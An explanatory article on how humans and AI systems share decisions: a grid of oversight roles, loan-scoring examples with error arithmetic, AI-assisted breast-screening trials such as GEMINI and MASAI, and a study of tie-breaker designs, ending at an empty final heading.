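# Human-in-the-Loop Configurations: Who Oversees an AI System, and Whether Humans or Machines Confirm or Advise

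## Who is in the loop and what they do there

A human-in-the-loop system is one in which people and a computer share the work of reaching a decision. For example, radiologists read scans alongside image-recognition software, and programmers approve each command that an AI agent proposes to run. Whoever builds such a system chooses who takes part, which may be a single expert, a committee or several thousand volunteers. They also choose what the people and the machine each do, and above all which of them can stop the other.

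Suppose a bank receives an application for a loan of €10,000. It has a loan officer, and it has a scoring model that estimates from the records of past customers how likely an applicant is to repay. The bank can put the two together in four ways:

- Humans confirm: the model proposes the loan, and the bank pays only if the officer signs.
- Humans advise: the officer interviews the applicant and enters a rating. The model weighs that rating together with income and payment history and issues the decision, which the officer cannot block.
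- Machines confirm: the officer decides to lend, and software checks the decision before the contract goes out. If the check fails, the contract stays in the drawer.
- Machines advise: the model produces a score, and the officer reads it and decides.

An applicant may have a poor score but a good explanation for it, such as a missed payment during a hospital stay. If the model only advises, the officer can consider the explanation and approve the loan. If the officer only confirms, the model never proposes the loan, so the officer has nothing to approve. If the officer only advises, the explanation can affect the decision only as much as the officer's rating can change the total. If the machine confirms, the officer may approve the loan, but the software may still hold the contract because of the missed payment.

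### The grid

In *Human in the Loop*, Nikita Lukianets put these four roles on one slide next to four kinds of human group: swarm, council, crowdsourcing and expert. Lukianets founded Open Ethics, an organisation that promotes public disclosures about how AI products work, and gave the talk at an online meeting on digital respiratory medicine in June 2021. The meeting's programme is in the European Respiratory Society's *Digital Health Summit 2021* (2021). A neighbouring slide separates two uses of people in the loop. In "learning" they label data to train a model, and in "control" they help to keep a working system safe. The grid of roles and groups belongs to control, though some of the cases that fit it best come from learning.

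Lukianets names the eight categories but does not define them or give a rule for choosing among them. The definitions below are therefore interpretations of the slide. Three properties are enough to tell the groups apart.

| Group | How many people | Do they see one another's views? | How their answers become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual expert | One | There is nobody else | The expert's answer stands |
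| Council | A few, known by name | Yes, in discussion | One joint decision, by consensus or by a vote after debate |
| Crowd | Many, usually strangers | No | A fixed rule, such as a majority or an average |
| Swarm | Several or many | Yes, continuously, while they answer | Members shift until the group settles on one answer |

On this reading, a crowd differs from a council less in size than in whether its members talk to one another. Ten loan officers are a crowd if they vote without talking and a council if they discuss the case first. Talking makes their judgments less independent. Council members can catch one another's slips, but they can also defer to the most senior person in the room. Crowd members cannot copy each other, but their errors may still coincide. A thousand people who look at the same blurred photograph, for example, can easily make the same mistake.

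Two properties separate the roles.

| Role | Who moves first | Whose refusal stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| Humans confirm | The machine | Either side's |
| Humans advise | The humans | Only the machine's |
| Machines confirm | The humans | Either side's |
| Machines advise | The machine | Only the humans' |

If a second party must confirm a decision, both have to agree before it takes effect, whereas a party that only advises can be overruled. The designer also has to specify which decisions need confirmation. A bank, for example, can require a second signature on every loan it grants, which protects its money, or only on refusals, which protects applicants.

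Pairing each group with each role gives sixteen configurations. The group is always the human side. Each cell below gives the loan version of one configuration, and italics mark the real cases that later sections discuss.

| | Individual expert | Council | Crowd | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans confirm | An officer signs each loan the model proposes. *One user and an AI agent; EU biometric checks; Utah's AI prescribing* | A credit committee debates the proposal and accepts or rejects it. *Meta's Oversight Board* | Many reviewers vote separately on the proposal. *Community Notes* | A group settles in real time on yes or no |
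| Humans advise | An officer's rating feeds the model | A committee's agreed rating feeds the model | Many separate ratings feed the model. *Galaxy Zoo and preference training* | The rating on which a group converges feeds the model. *Radiologists as a swarm* |
| Machines confirm | Software checks an officer's decision. *Clinicians in Nairobi* | Software checks a committee's decision | Software checks the result of a vote | Software checks the answer on which a group converged |
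| Machines advise | An officer reads a score and decides. *Breast screening; AI advice and a human tie-breaker* | A committee discusses the case with the score in front of it | Many lenders read the score and decide separately | A group reads the score while it converges |

Some of these placings are rough. Breast screening alone spreads over several cells, and the table lists it once.

### Where the labels blur

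A role in practice can differ from the role on paper, as in the case of SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. On paper, its machines advise and the banks decide. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it mattered whether the score was such a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it is, insofar as banks give it a determining role (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The German court that had referred the case found that they did. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the key finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

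Advice that people always follow is effectively a decision. A high rate of agreement suggests to an outsider that this is happening, but it is weak evidence because a good score and a good officer will agree most of the time anyway. Cases in which the score was wrong and the officer had the means to notice are better evidence. If the officer followed the score in those cases too, the likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

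Conversely, a check that the human can dismiss is advice that comes late. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes. The software flags the diabetes, and the physician may change the prescription or answer that the pain is acute and keep it. The software responds after the human has decided, as a machine that confirms would, but like a machine that advises, it cannot block the decision. Late advice can be useful because the physician has already formed a view before seeing it, but it should not be counted as a required second approval.

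Natarajan and colleagues generalize from such examples, distinguishing systems in which the AI decides and humans correct it from systems in which a human decides and the AI assists. They reserve "human in the loop" for the first kind and call the second "AI in the loop". They also point out that one kind often contains the other. Spotting a known interaction between two drugs, for example, is a narrow task that can be left to a machine, within a diagnosis that the doctor makes. A system's cell therefore depends on which decision is being classified. This explains part of the dispute over SCHUFA, where no human took part in the score but a bank employee took part in the loan decision.

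### In, on and over the loop

*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces "human in the loop" to American military engineering of the 1950s, where the human was one component in the control of missile fire and ideally behaved as simply as an amplifier. The paper lists ten uses of the phrase since then. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission distinguished three roles. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of a system. A human on the loop intervenes during the design cycle and monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the whole activity, including whether to use the system at all. Some publications write "over the loop" instead of "on the loop".

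Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, drop the spatial metaphor and classify the human's role by what would happen if the human did nothing. The human is constitutive, or "in the loop", if no decision would result. The human is corrective, or "on the loop", if decisions would still result but the human could prevent, change or override one. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch. The expert group's human "in the loop", who only *can* intervene, may be "on the loop" by this test.

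On a well-known scale of automation, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, although the scale treats it as one more step in machine authority. In the loan example, if the officer does not respond, the bank pays nobody under an approval rule and everybody under a veto rule. The grid has a cell for approval (an individual expert confirms) but none for veto, because its roles do not specify what happens when the human does not respond.

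The grid also does not specify when the human acts. Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of timing for a corrective human. An officer who watches payments go out and can stop one is synchronous. One who audits last week's payments and adjusts the model is asynchronous, and can only improve later decisions. One who sets a €10,000 ceiling in advance and revises it based on results is anticipatory. A bank that holds its decisions for a week until someone has reviewed the batch still has synchronous control, because the review comes before any decision takes effect. In the grid, a committee that must agree before an action and a board that reviews the action months later both count as "a council confirms", although only the committee can stop the action before it affects someone.

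AI agents carry out long chains of actions, so timing also involves choosing when to require human approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends approval checkpoints at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

A person with formal authority to intervene may also have too little time to use it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) discuss the March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified what it detected for most of that time, and first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down, was free to brake at any moment, but 0.2 seconds is about as long as a person takes to react.

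People in the loop can also have plenty of time but little power. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor worked asynchronously and covered at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used their feedback to change the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

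Baum and Laux also distinguish cases by where the human's judgment comes from. They call a judge's relation to a risk score complementary, because the judge can still reason about the case without the score. They call a surgeon's relation to an augmented-reality overlay hybrid when the surgeon can see tissue boundaries only through the overlay and could not form the same judgment without it. (Elsewhere in this field, "complementarity" means that human and machine together do better than either alone.) The distinction matters for any human whose job is to check the machine. An intensive-care doctor who has used a warning system for years may come to recognize danger by the system's criteria, and will then tend to miss what it misses, even when free to overrule it.

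### How much the human's answer can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify the same arrangements by a different measure taken from computability theory, the mathematics of what a machine can compute in principle. An oracle machine is a program that can ask an outside source a question at certain points and continue with the reply. Here the outside source is the human. A question counts as a real query only if different replies lead to different sets of possible outputs, so a question whose reply the program ignores does not count.

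Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three forms of human-in-the-loop setup by the number of real queries the program makes to the human. In trivial monitoring, it makes none, and the human can only let the program run or halt it, as when a route planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action (formally, a many-one reduction), the program makes exactly one query, then stops and outputs the human's reply, as when the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In involved interaction (a Turing reduction that is not also a many-one reduction), the program makes more than one query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. For example, the driver might settle the destination, the stops and the kind of road through an exchange with the planner in which each reply shapes the next question.

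This differs from Baum and Laux's classification. They count an officer who must sign or refuse each proposed loan as a full human in the loop, since no loan goes out without the signature. Chiodo and colleagues classify the same officer as a trivial monitor. Both descriptions are correct, because the officer's approval is required but the officer has no say over the amount, the interest rate or which applicants to review.

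Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where safety is at stake. Their theoretical argument is that each real query exposes an intermediate step of an otherwise opaque computation and lets the human contribute something the machine lacks. They also acknowledge practical drawbacks. People tire over long exchanges, and many small interactions can give them very little influence while appearing to give them a lot. When something goes wrong after forty exchanges, it is hard to work out which one caused it. The form of the queries also matters, because humans cannot answer every question a theoretical oracle could. A driver can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but cannot choose from a list of 1,048,576 routes, although both carry the same information.

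All of these schemes describe cases that both a human and a machine handle, but many systems divide the cases between them. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes three patterns in research on joint decisions. In the first, the human accepts or rejects the machine's output. In the second, the two correct each other repeatedly. In the third, a sorting step sends each case to either the human or the machine, and only that one judges it. A forum, for example, might let software handle obvious spam and send sarcastic posts to a moderator. This third pattern saves the most human time, but the grid has no cell for it. The closest option is to name one configuration for the cases that reach a person and note that no human is involved in the rest.

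### Whose errors, and which errors

A bank could get every one of these choices right and still lend by a standard that the public would reject. Rahwan (2017) addresses this problem in *Society-in-the-Loop*. He says a human in the loop catches misbehaviour and provides someone to hold accountable. In his hypothetical example of misbehaviour, a credit system refuses an adult because someone mistyped the applicant's age, an error a clerk might spot from the photograph. Both jobs assume that everyone agrees on the goal, as passengers and pilots agree that a plane should land safely. Putting an expert in the loop does not settle questions where people disagree on the goal, such as how the makers of driverless cars should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. Rahwan therefore defines society in the loop as human in the loop plus a social contract, meaning an agreement about which values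 take priority and who bears the burdens.

None of the four groups in the grid is a society in this sense. A crowd can help find out what people want, as when Rahwan and his co-authors collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about driverless cars. But a crowd that rates individual cases is applying a standard that somebody else has usually set.

A lending model can make two kinds of error, and someone bears the consequences of each. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, and the model flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 who would repay. Because the model looks for defaults, "will default" is the positive result. The 90 flagged applicants who would repay are therefore false positives, and the 20 defaulters the model misses are false negatives.

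- The 20 defaulters whom it misses are false negatives. Its sensitivity, the share of true positives that it finds, is 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The 90 good payers whom it flags are false positives. Its specificity, the share of true negatives that it correctly leaves alone, is 810 out of 900, or 90%.

Fewer than half of the 170 people flagged would have defaulted, even though both percentages seem high. This happens whenever what is being looked for is rare, as cancer is in a screening programme.

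Now suppose there is also an officer who, judging alone, is exactly as accurate as the model. We assume for now that the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Rule | Defaulters who get a loan (false negatives) | Good payers refused (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | 20 | 90 |
| The officer must confirm each refusal | 36 | 9 |
| The officer must confirm each loan | 4 | 171 |

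If the officer and the model must both agree to refuse a loan, the only good payers refused are those whom both misjudge, which is a tenth of a tenth of 900, or 9. But either of them can let a defaulter through. If both must agree to grant a loan, fewer defaulters get through, but either can turn away a good payer. The two rules give very different results with the same officer and model, and the choice between the rules depends on whether a bad loan or an unfair refusal does more harm, and to whom.

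The results in that table depend mostly on the assumption that the officer's and the model's mistakes are unrelated. If the officer misjudges exactly the same applicants as the model, because both rely on the same misleading payment record or because the officer has seen the score and trusts it, all three rows become 20 and 90. Real pairs fall somewhere between these two cases. The bank can't tell where from the two accuracy figures alone. It needs a record of both verdicts on the same applicants, each made without knowledge of the other.

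## Breast screening: seventeen ways to combine radiologists and an AI

Breast screening programmes take X-ray images, called mammograms, of large numbers of women who have no symptoms. About one examination in a hundred leads to a diagnosis of cancer. The United Kingdom's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 71 every three years. A standard examination consists of four images, two of each breast, and ends in one of two decisions. "Recall" brings the woman back for further tests, and "no recall" means she waits for her next invitation.

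Two people read each examination. They may be radiologists, who are doctors, or radiographers with extra training. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires this double reading and advises services to pair inexperienced readers with experienced ones. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) describes three outcomes. If both readers decide against recall, nothing more happens. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a senior reader or a small panel makes the final decision. If both decide to recall, some centres call the woman back at once and others send the case to arbitration too.

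Xi and Golden (2026) report in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the second reader sees the first reader's opinion at some NHS services but not at others. Under the grid's definitions, two readers who cannot see each other's opinions are a crowd of two, and an arbitration panel that discusses a case is a council.

All this takes a lot of expert time, most of it spent confirming that there is nothing to find. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. This is why there is interest in giving some of the reading to software. There are many ways to do that, but a trial usually tests only one or two.

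de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared seventeen. Their study, GEMINI, took place in Aberdeen between February and October 2023 and covered 10,889 women. The AI, a commercial product called Mia, gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. The vendor supplies several preset thresholds, of which the study used four.

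Two of the seventeen workflows use the AI as an extra check, five use it to reduce the number of readings, and ten do both. The team specified all seventeen before collecting data and named one as primary, so nobody could choose the best-performing workflow afterwards and present it as the planned one. Some authors worked for the vendor, but the university and NHS team ran the analysis in a workspace the vendor could not access.

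Every woman received routine double reading, and only one of the seventeen workflows, an extra check, ran live. The AI assessed the same examinations at the same time, but the readers could not see its results during routine reading and arbitration. The team therefore had a record of independent verdicts, which the bank in the loan example lacked, and could use it to calculate what would have happened under the other sixteen workflows.

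### An extra check on "no recall"

In the live workflow, two people read the examination as usual and a third settles any disagreement. If they decide to recall the woman, the AI plays no part. If they decide against recall and the AI does too, the decision stands. If the AI instead recommends recall, two or three senior readers review the examination, with yellow outlines around the regions the AI flagged as suspicious, and make the final decision.

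In the grid, this starts as machines confirming, since a "no recall" takes effect only after the AI has checked it. A failed check brings in a council, whereas at the bank it blocks the decision. The AI then becomes an adviser, because the council's senior readers can look at its outlines and dismiss them.

The AI flagged 1,345 examinations that routine reading had cleared, about one in eight of the total. The panels recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer. That is one cancer for every five extra recalls, about the same yield as routine recalls at this centre. Seven of the cancers were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding breast tissue. In four of the 11 cases, one reader had wanted to recall the woman, but a third reader had decided against it in routine arbitration. In the other seven cases, both readers had missed the cancer.

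The panels rejected 96% of the AI's suggestions. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged examinations and still found three of the cancers among those. In over half of the cases they dismissed, the suspicious region showed no notable change from earlier mammograms, which the panels could see but the AI does not use.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated the same check with a higher threshold. It would have flagged 896 examinations instead of 1,345, led to 45 recalls instead of 55, and found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the eleventh cancer therefore took 449 more reviews and ten more recalls, compared with about 90 reviews for each of the first ten. Whether the extra work is worthwhile for a service depends on how many senior readers it has and what else they would be doing.

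### Triage and triage negatives

An extra check finds more cancers but adds work. Saving work requires dropping some of the second readings, and the study simulated two rules for choosing which ones to drop.

Under both rules, one person reads the examination first. If this reader decides against recall and the AI agrees, the case ends with one human reading instead of two. If the AI disagrees with that decision, a second person reads the examination and the case continues as in ordinary double reading.

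The rules differ when the first reader wants to recall the woman for tests. Under the rule that de Vries and colleagues call "triage", the AI's agreement is again enough, and no second person reads the examination. Under "triage negatives", a second person reads every examination that the first reader wants to recall, whatever the AI recommends.

Both rules belong in the cell where a machine confirms an individual expert's decision. "Triage" requires confirmation of every decision, while "triage negatives" requires it only for "no recall". The AI cannot overturn the first reader under either rule. If it does not confirm the decision, the case goes to another person.

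Recalls fell under both rules, even though there were fewer readings. In routine screening, the second reader sometimes objects to a "no recall", and arbitration sometimes upholds the objection. If the AI's result matches the first reader's, the second reader never sees the case and cannot object. Most such objections turn out to be false alarms, so most of the women affected are better off. But a cancer that only the second reader would have noticed may go undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening.

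"Triage" at the highest of the four thresholds would have saved 44% of human readings and missed one cancer that routine reading found. "Triage negatives" at a lower threshold would have saved 37% and missed none. The difference is about 1,500 readings, or roughly 25 hours of work at one minute per reading. "Triage negatives" would have required those extra hours, but it would have found one more cancer and recalled about 30 fewer women.

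This comparison slightly favours "triage negatives", because the two workflows differ in threshold as well as in rule. One cancer out of 106 could also easily be chance. Oberije and colleagues, most of whom also worked for the vendor, simulated the same two rules on 306,839 examinations from three English centres. "Triage" saved 42.5% of readings and "triage negatives" saved 39.6%. Each rule detected about one fewer cancer per 10,000 examinations than double reading. At that rate, a study the size of GEMINI would miss about one cancer on average under either rule, so its result of none does not guarantee that no cancers will be missed.

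### The primary workflow and the price of a larger panel

The primary workflow combines "triage negatives" with the extra check:

1. One person reads the examination.
2. If that person decides against recall and the AI's score is low, nobody else reads it. Otherwise a second person does, and arbitration settles any disagreement.
3. If the outcome is "no recall" but the AI's score is high, senior readers review the examination and decide.

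A middling score is enough to bring in a second reader, but bringing in the senior panel takes a higher score.

| Workflow | Cancers found (routine reading found 106) | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check alone | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| "Triage" alone, highest threshold | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| "Triage negatives" alone, lower threshold | The same | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
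| Primary workflow | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | 31% fewer |

The primary workflow would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with almost the same number of recalls. It would have avoided about 60 routine recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer, and added recalls of 55 other women, 11 of whom had cancer.

The table assumes that one senior reader reviews each flagged examination. De Vries and colleagues count a review by two people as two readings, so the extra check adds one reading per arbiter for each flagged examination. Each arbiter therefore adds 1,345 readings, about 6% of the routine workload. Before this check, "triage negatives" reduces the workload by 37%. The reduction falls to 31% with one arbiter, 25% with two and 19% with three.

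The university's announcement, *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, reports the rise in detection alongside a possible workload reduction of more than 30%. But the panels that found the 11 cancers had two or three members, and with those panels the reduction was 19% to 25%. Nobody tested whether one senior reader working alone would have found all 11. Counting readings also overstates the time the extra check takes, since nine in ten reviews took a minute or less.

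Services with other priorities might prefer one of three similar combinations, which did better than routine reading on every measure tested. These combinations would have found 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers with 2.9% to 5.6% fewer recalls. With one arbiter, they would also have required 33% to 36% fewer readings.

It is uncertain how much of these savings a working clinic would see. The extra check was actually carried out, but the effects of the triage steps were calculated from decisions that people made under the old rules. A first reader who knows that nobody else may look at the examination could become more careful, or could rely on the AI and become less careful. Second readers would also see a different mix of cases, with most of the obviously normal ones gone.

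The AI also could not read 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they fell outside its intended use. Those women would still need two human readers, which brings a 31% saving down to about 28% across all the examinations sent to it. (A software fault kept the images of a further 4,992 women from reaching the AI at all, but their cancer and recall rates were much the same as everyone else's.)

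The largest gap in the evidence is the cancers that neither the readers nor the AI found. Some of these will be diagnosed between one screening and the next, as interval cancers. GEMINI needs three years of follow-up to count them and had not completed it when the results came out in March 2026. Until that follow-up is complete, the study can show that one workflow finds more cancers than another, but not what share of all cancers either finds.

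### MASAI: a score that sets the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial has those follow-up data. It was also randomised, so its AI workflow affected real patients' care and ran alongside a comparison group.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes how MASAI uses an AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination. The AI scores the examination from 1 to 10 before anyone reads it. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the radiologists see the AI's marks on the images. Women in the top 1% of risk come back for tests unless a radiologist identifies an obvious false alarm.

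For most women, the AI advises and one radiologist decides. For the top 1%, the arrangement is closer to a human veto, since recall is the default and a radiologist has to find a reason to stop it. The score also determines how many radiologists read each examination, though in MASAI at least one always does. No human confirms this sorting case by case, and the grid has no cell for it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes for 105,934 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening and half standard double reading.

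| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the AI workflow would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a statistical uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The workflow therefore met the trial's target, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger. The gain held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began.

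Interval cancers matter so much here because a count of detected cancers can mislead. Some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding more of them makes a programme look better without helping anyone. A woman whose cancer appears between screenings would probably have wanted the programme to find it.

The Swedish arrangement achieved these results with 44% fewer readings, a saving similar to the one simulated for "triage" in Aberdeen. Both arrangements go by that name, but they work differently. In Aberdeen a person judges each case first and the case is closed if the AI agrees, whereas in Sweden the AI scores the case first and a person always makes the final decision.

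### When the saved work comes back as arbitration

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations to compare ways of adding AI to a screening programme. Most of the studies were simulations on past data. On average, the AI workflows found as many cancers and recalled as many women as conventional reading, but results differed between workflows that sorted examinations by AI score and those that replaced the second reader with the AI.

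Workflows that sorted examinations by AI score kept cancer detection steady and cut recalls by 11%. Most of them reduced initial readings by 44% to 70%, and where the studies reported arbitrations, the number fell or stayed about the same. Many of these workflows let the AI clear low-risk examinations without a human reading, which helps explain the arbitration numbers, since an examination that nobody reads cannot produce a disagreement.

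Replacing the second reader entirely with the AI usually halved the initial readings too, and it kept detection about level. But someone then had to settle every disagreement between the remaining reader and the AI. The change in arbitrations ranged from a 21% fall in a Swedish study to a 305% rise in an Australian simulation.

A rise of that size can cancel much of the reader time the AI saves. In the Australian simulation, arbitrations rose from about 5 to about 20 per 100 examinations. Replacing the second reader saves 100 readings per 100 examinations. If an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as an ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, the 15 additional arbitrations take as much time as 75 readings, which leaves a net saving of about 25. With a higher threshold, the simulation produced only about 5 additional arbitrations, equivalent to 25 readings, which would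 leave a net saving of about 75.

The workflows in Aberdeen reduce this problem by sending a case to an ordinary second reading when the first reader and the AI disagree. The case goes to arbitration only if the two human readers then disagree.

Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google and had human readers arbitrate the results, whereas most simulations of a replaced reader have to guess what the arbiters would have decided. They used past examinations of 50,000 women from two London centres, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases that each centre's own rules would have sent to arbitration. Initial readings fell by 46%, after allowing for examinations that the AI could not read. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, but Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36%. At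 the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall, arbitrations rose by 22%, because it was already arbitrating far more cases, and they estimate that total reading time would fall by 44%.

Sensitivity and specificity after arbitration were about the same as with two human readers. The arbiters rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, but they also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. In 80 of those, the original screening had missed the cancer, which was found only between screenings or at the next round. Before arbitration, one reader paired with the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, against 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%.

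The locations of the AI's marks make it harder to conclude that the arbiters should have trusted it more. Of the 84 overruled cases in which experts had recorded where the cancer was, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. In another 20 it had marked the cancer but also something else. An arbiter who dismisses an outlined patch of healthy tissue has read the image correctly, even if there is a tumour elsewhere in the breast. This also matters for a hopeful figure from Oberije and colleagues, whose AI flagged 41% of interval cancers, because a flag adds nothing to detection unless the person who reviews it can see what is wrong.

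Which reader the AI replaces also matters. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) simulated replacing either the first or the second reader on 249,402 Danish examinations. The second readers were more experienced. With the same AI and threshold, replacing the first reader left sensitivity roughly unchanged, while replacing the second lowered it by 1.6 percentage points. A hospital that uses AI to relieve its scarcest experts may therefore detect fewer cancers.

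### The EDITH trial

England began a larger test, the EDITH trial, in November 2026. It is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

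The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arrangements, which the organisers assign at random to clinic days. The first is standard double reading, and the second replaces the second reader with an AI. In the third, the AI's score determines whether one or two people read the examination, and a very high score always leads to arbitration. People make the final decision in all three.

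If the AI cannot read an examination, two people will read it, but the analysis will still count the woman in her assigned group, so the results will include the kind of cases that GEMINI had to leave out. The organisers consider one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women worthwhile and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. They will also record how often each arrangement leads to arbitration. They can run the final analysis, which will include interval cancers, only after the women have had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up.

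## AI advice compared with independent judgment and a human tie-breaker

In some breast-screening workflows, a person and an AI read the same mammogram separately, and if they disagree, another person decides. A bank could likewise have a loan officer and a scoring model assess each application without seeing the other's answer, and have a second officer review only the applications on which they differ. In the simpler and more common design, one person sees the AI's answer and then decides.

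Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two designs. They call the one with a tie-breaker the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case, and neither has access to the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, that answer stands.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

The result is always the majority view of two people and one machine, because a third vote could not change the result when the first two agree. This means at least one person always chose the final answer. In the grid, the tree starts with a machine confirming an expert's decision, while the simpler design has a machine advising an expert.

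### Ten datasets

The comparison, published in April 2026, used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, and endoscopists judged growths found during colonoscopies. Other participants tried to spot deepfake videos, false headlines or fake hotel reviews. Others judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or predicted which offenders the police would arrest again.

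The researchers reanalyzed recorded choices rather than running a live trial, and nobody in the data worked as a tie-breaker. For each case, they took the answers that people had given without AI advice, formed every possible pair of people, and calculated how often the tree would have produced the right answer. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and might take more care over it or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

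The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 percentage points (beer reviews) and 6.6 (hotel reviews). The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, with an uncertainty range from 3.7 to 5.3. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Because it both hides the AI's answer from the first person and adds another person for disputed cases, the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

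The two designs differ only in how they settle disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. They adopted correct opposing advice only 34% of the time, but they also rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. They sided with a correct AI in 71% of cases but rejected a wrong one in only 47%. The tree thus gains 37 points on 21% of cases and loses 33 points on 13%, a net gain of about 3.5 points across all cases. (This is a little below the pooled advantage, which comes from a separate statistical model.)

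In four of the datasets, one group judged with advice and a different group judged without it. For these, the researchers had to infer from the difference between the groups how often people changed their minds, so the figures for advised people are partly estimates.

### Where the tree lost

The tree did 11.9 points worse than advice on the cases that the AI got wrong, but 10.4 points better on the cases that the AI got right. It did better overall because the AI got 77% of the cases right. If the two gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its lead once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. An organisation that fears the AI's mistakes much more than its staff's also has a reason to prefer advice.

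The tree also depends on a competent tie-breaker. In five datasets, the same people had judged with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could sort them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The tree was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than advice when the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, and 5.6 to 17 points more accurate when the tie-breaker came from the top third. With a top-third tie-breaker, the gain was largest when the first judge was weakest. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and senior doctors judge only those where the junior doctor and the AI disagree.

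The tree had a smaller advantage over AI advice when the AI gave more than a bare answer, for example by highlighting the words that had influenced it. Four datasets included such conditions. The tree did better in 11 of these 16 comparisons, roughly the same in two and worse in three. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is nearly guessing will overrule a good AI about half the time. The largest loss, 6 points, came when participants saw the AI's verdict and a statement of the AI's accuracy.

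The count of 11 wins overstates the tree's advantage, however, because in three of them participants saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's verdict, so they had no answer to adopt. In the conditions where participants did receive advice, the tree had eight wins, two ties and three losses. In four of those eight wins, the estimated probability that the advantage exceeded one point was only 51% to 55%.

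### Calculating the two accuracies

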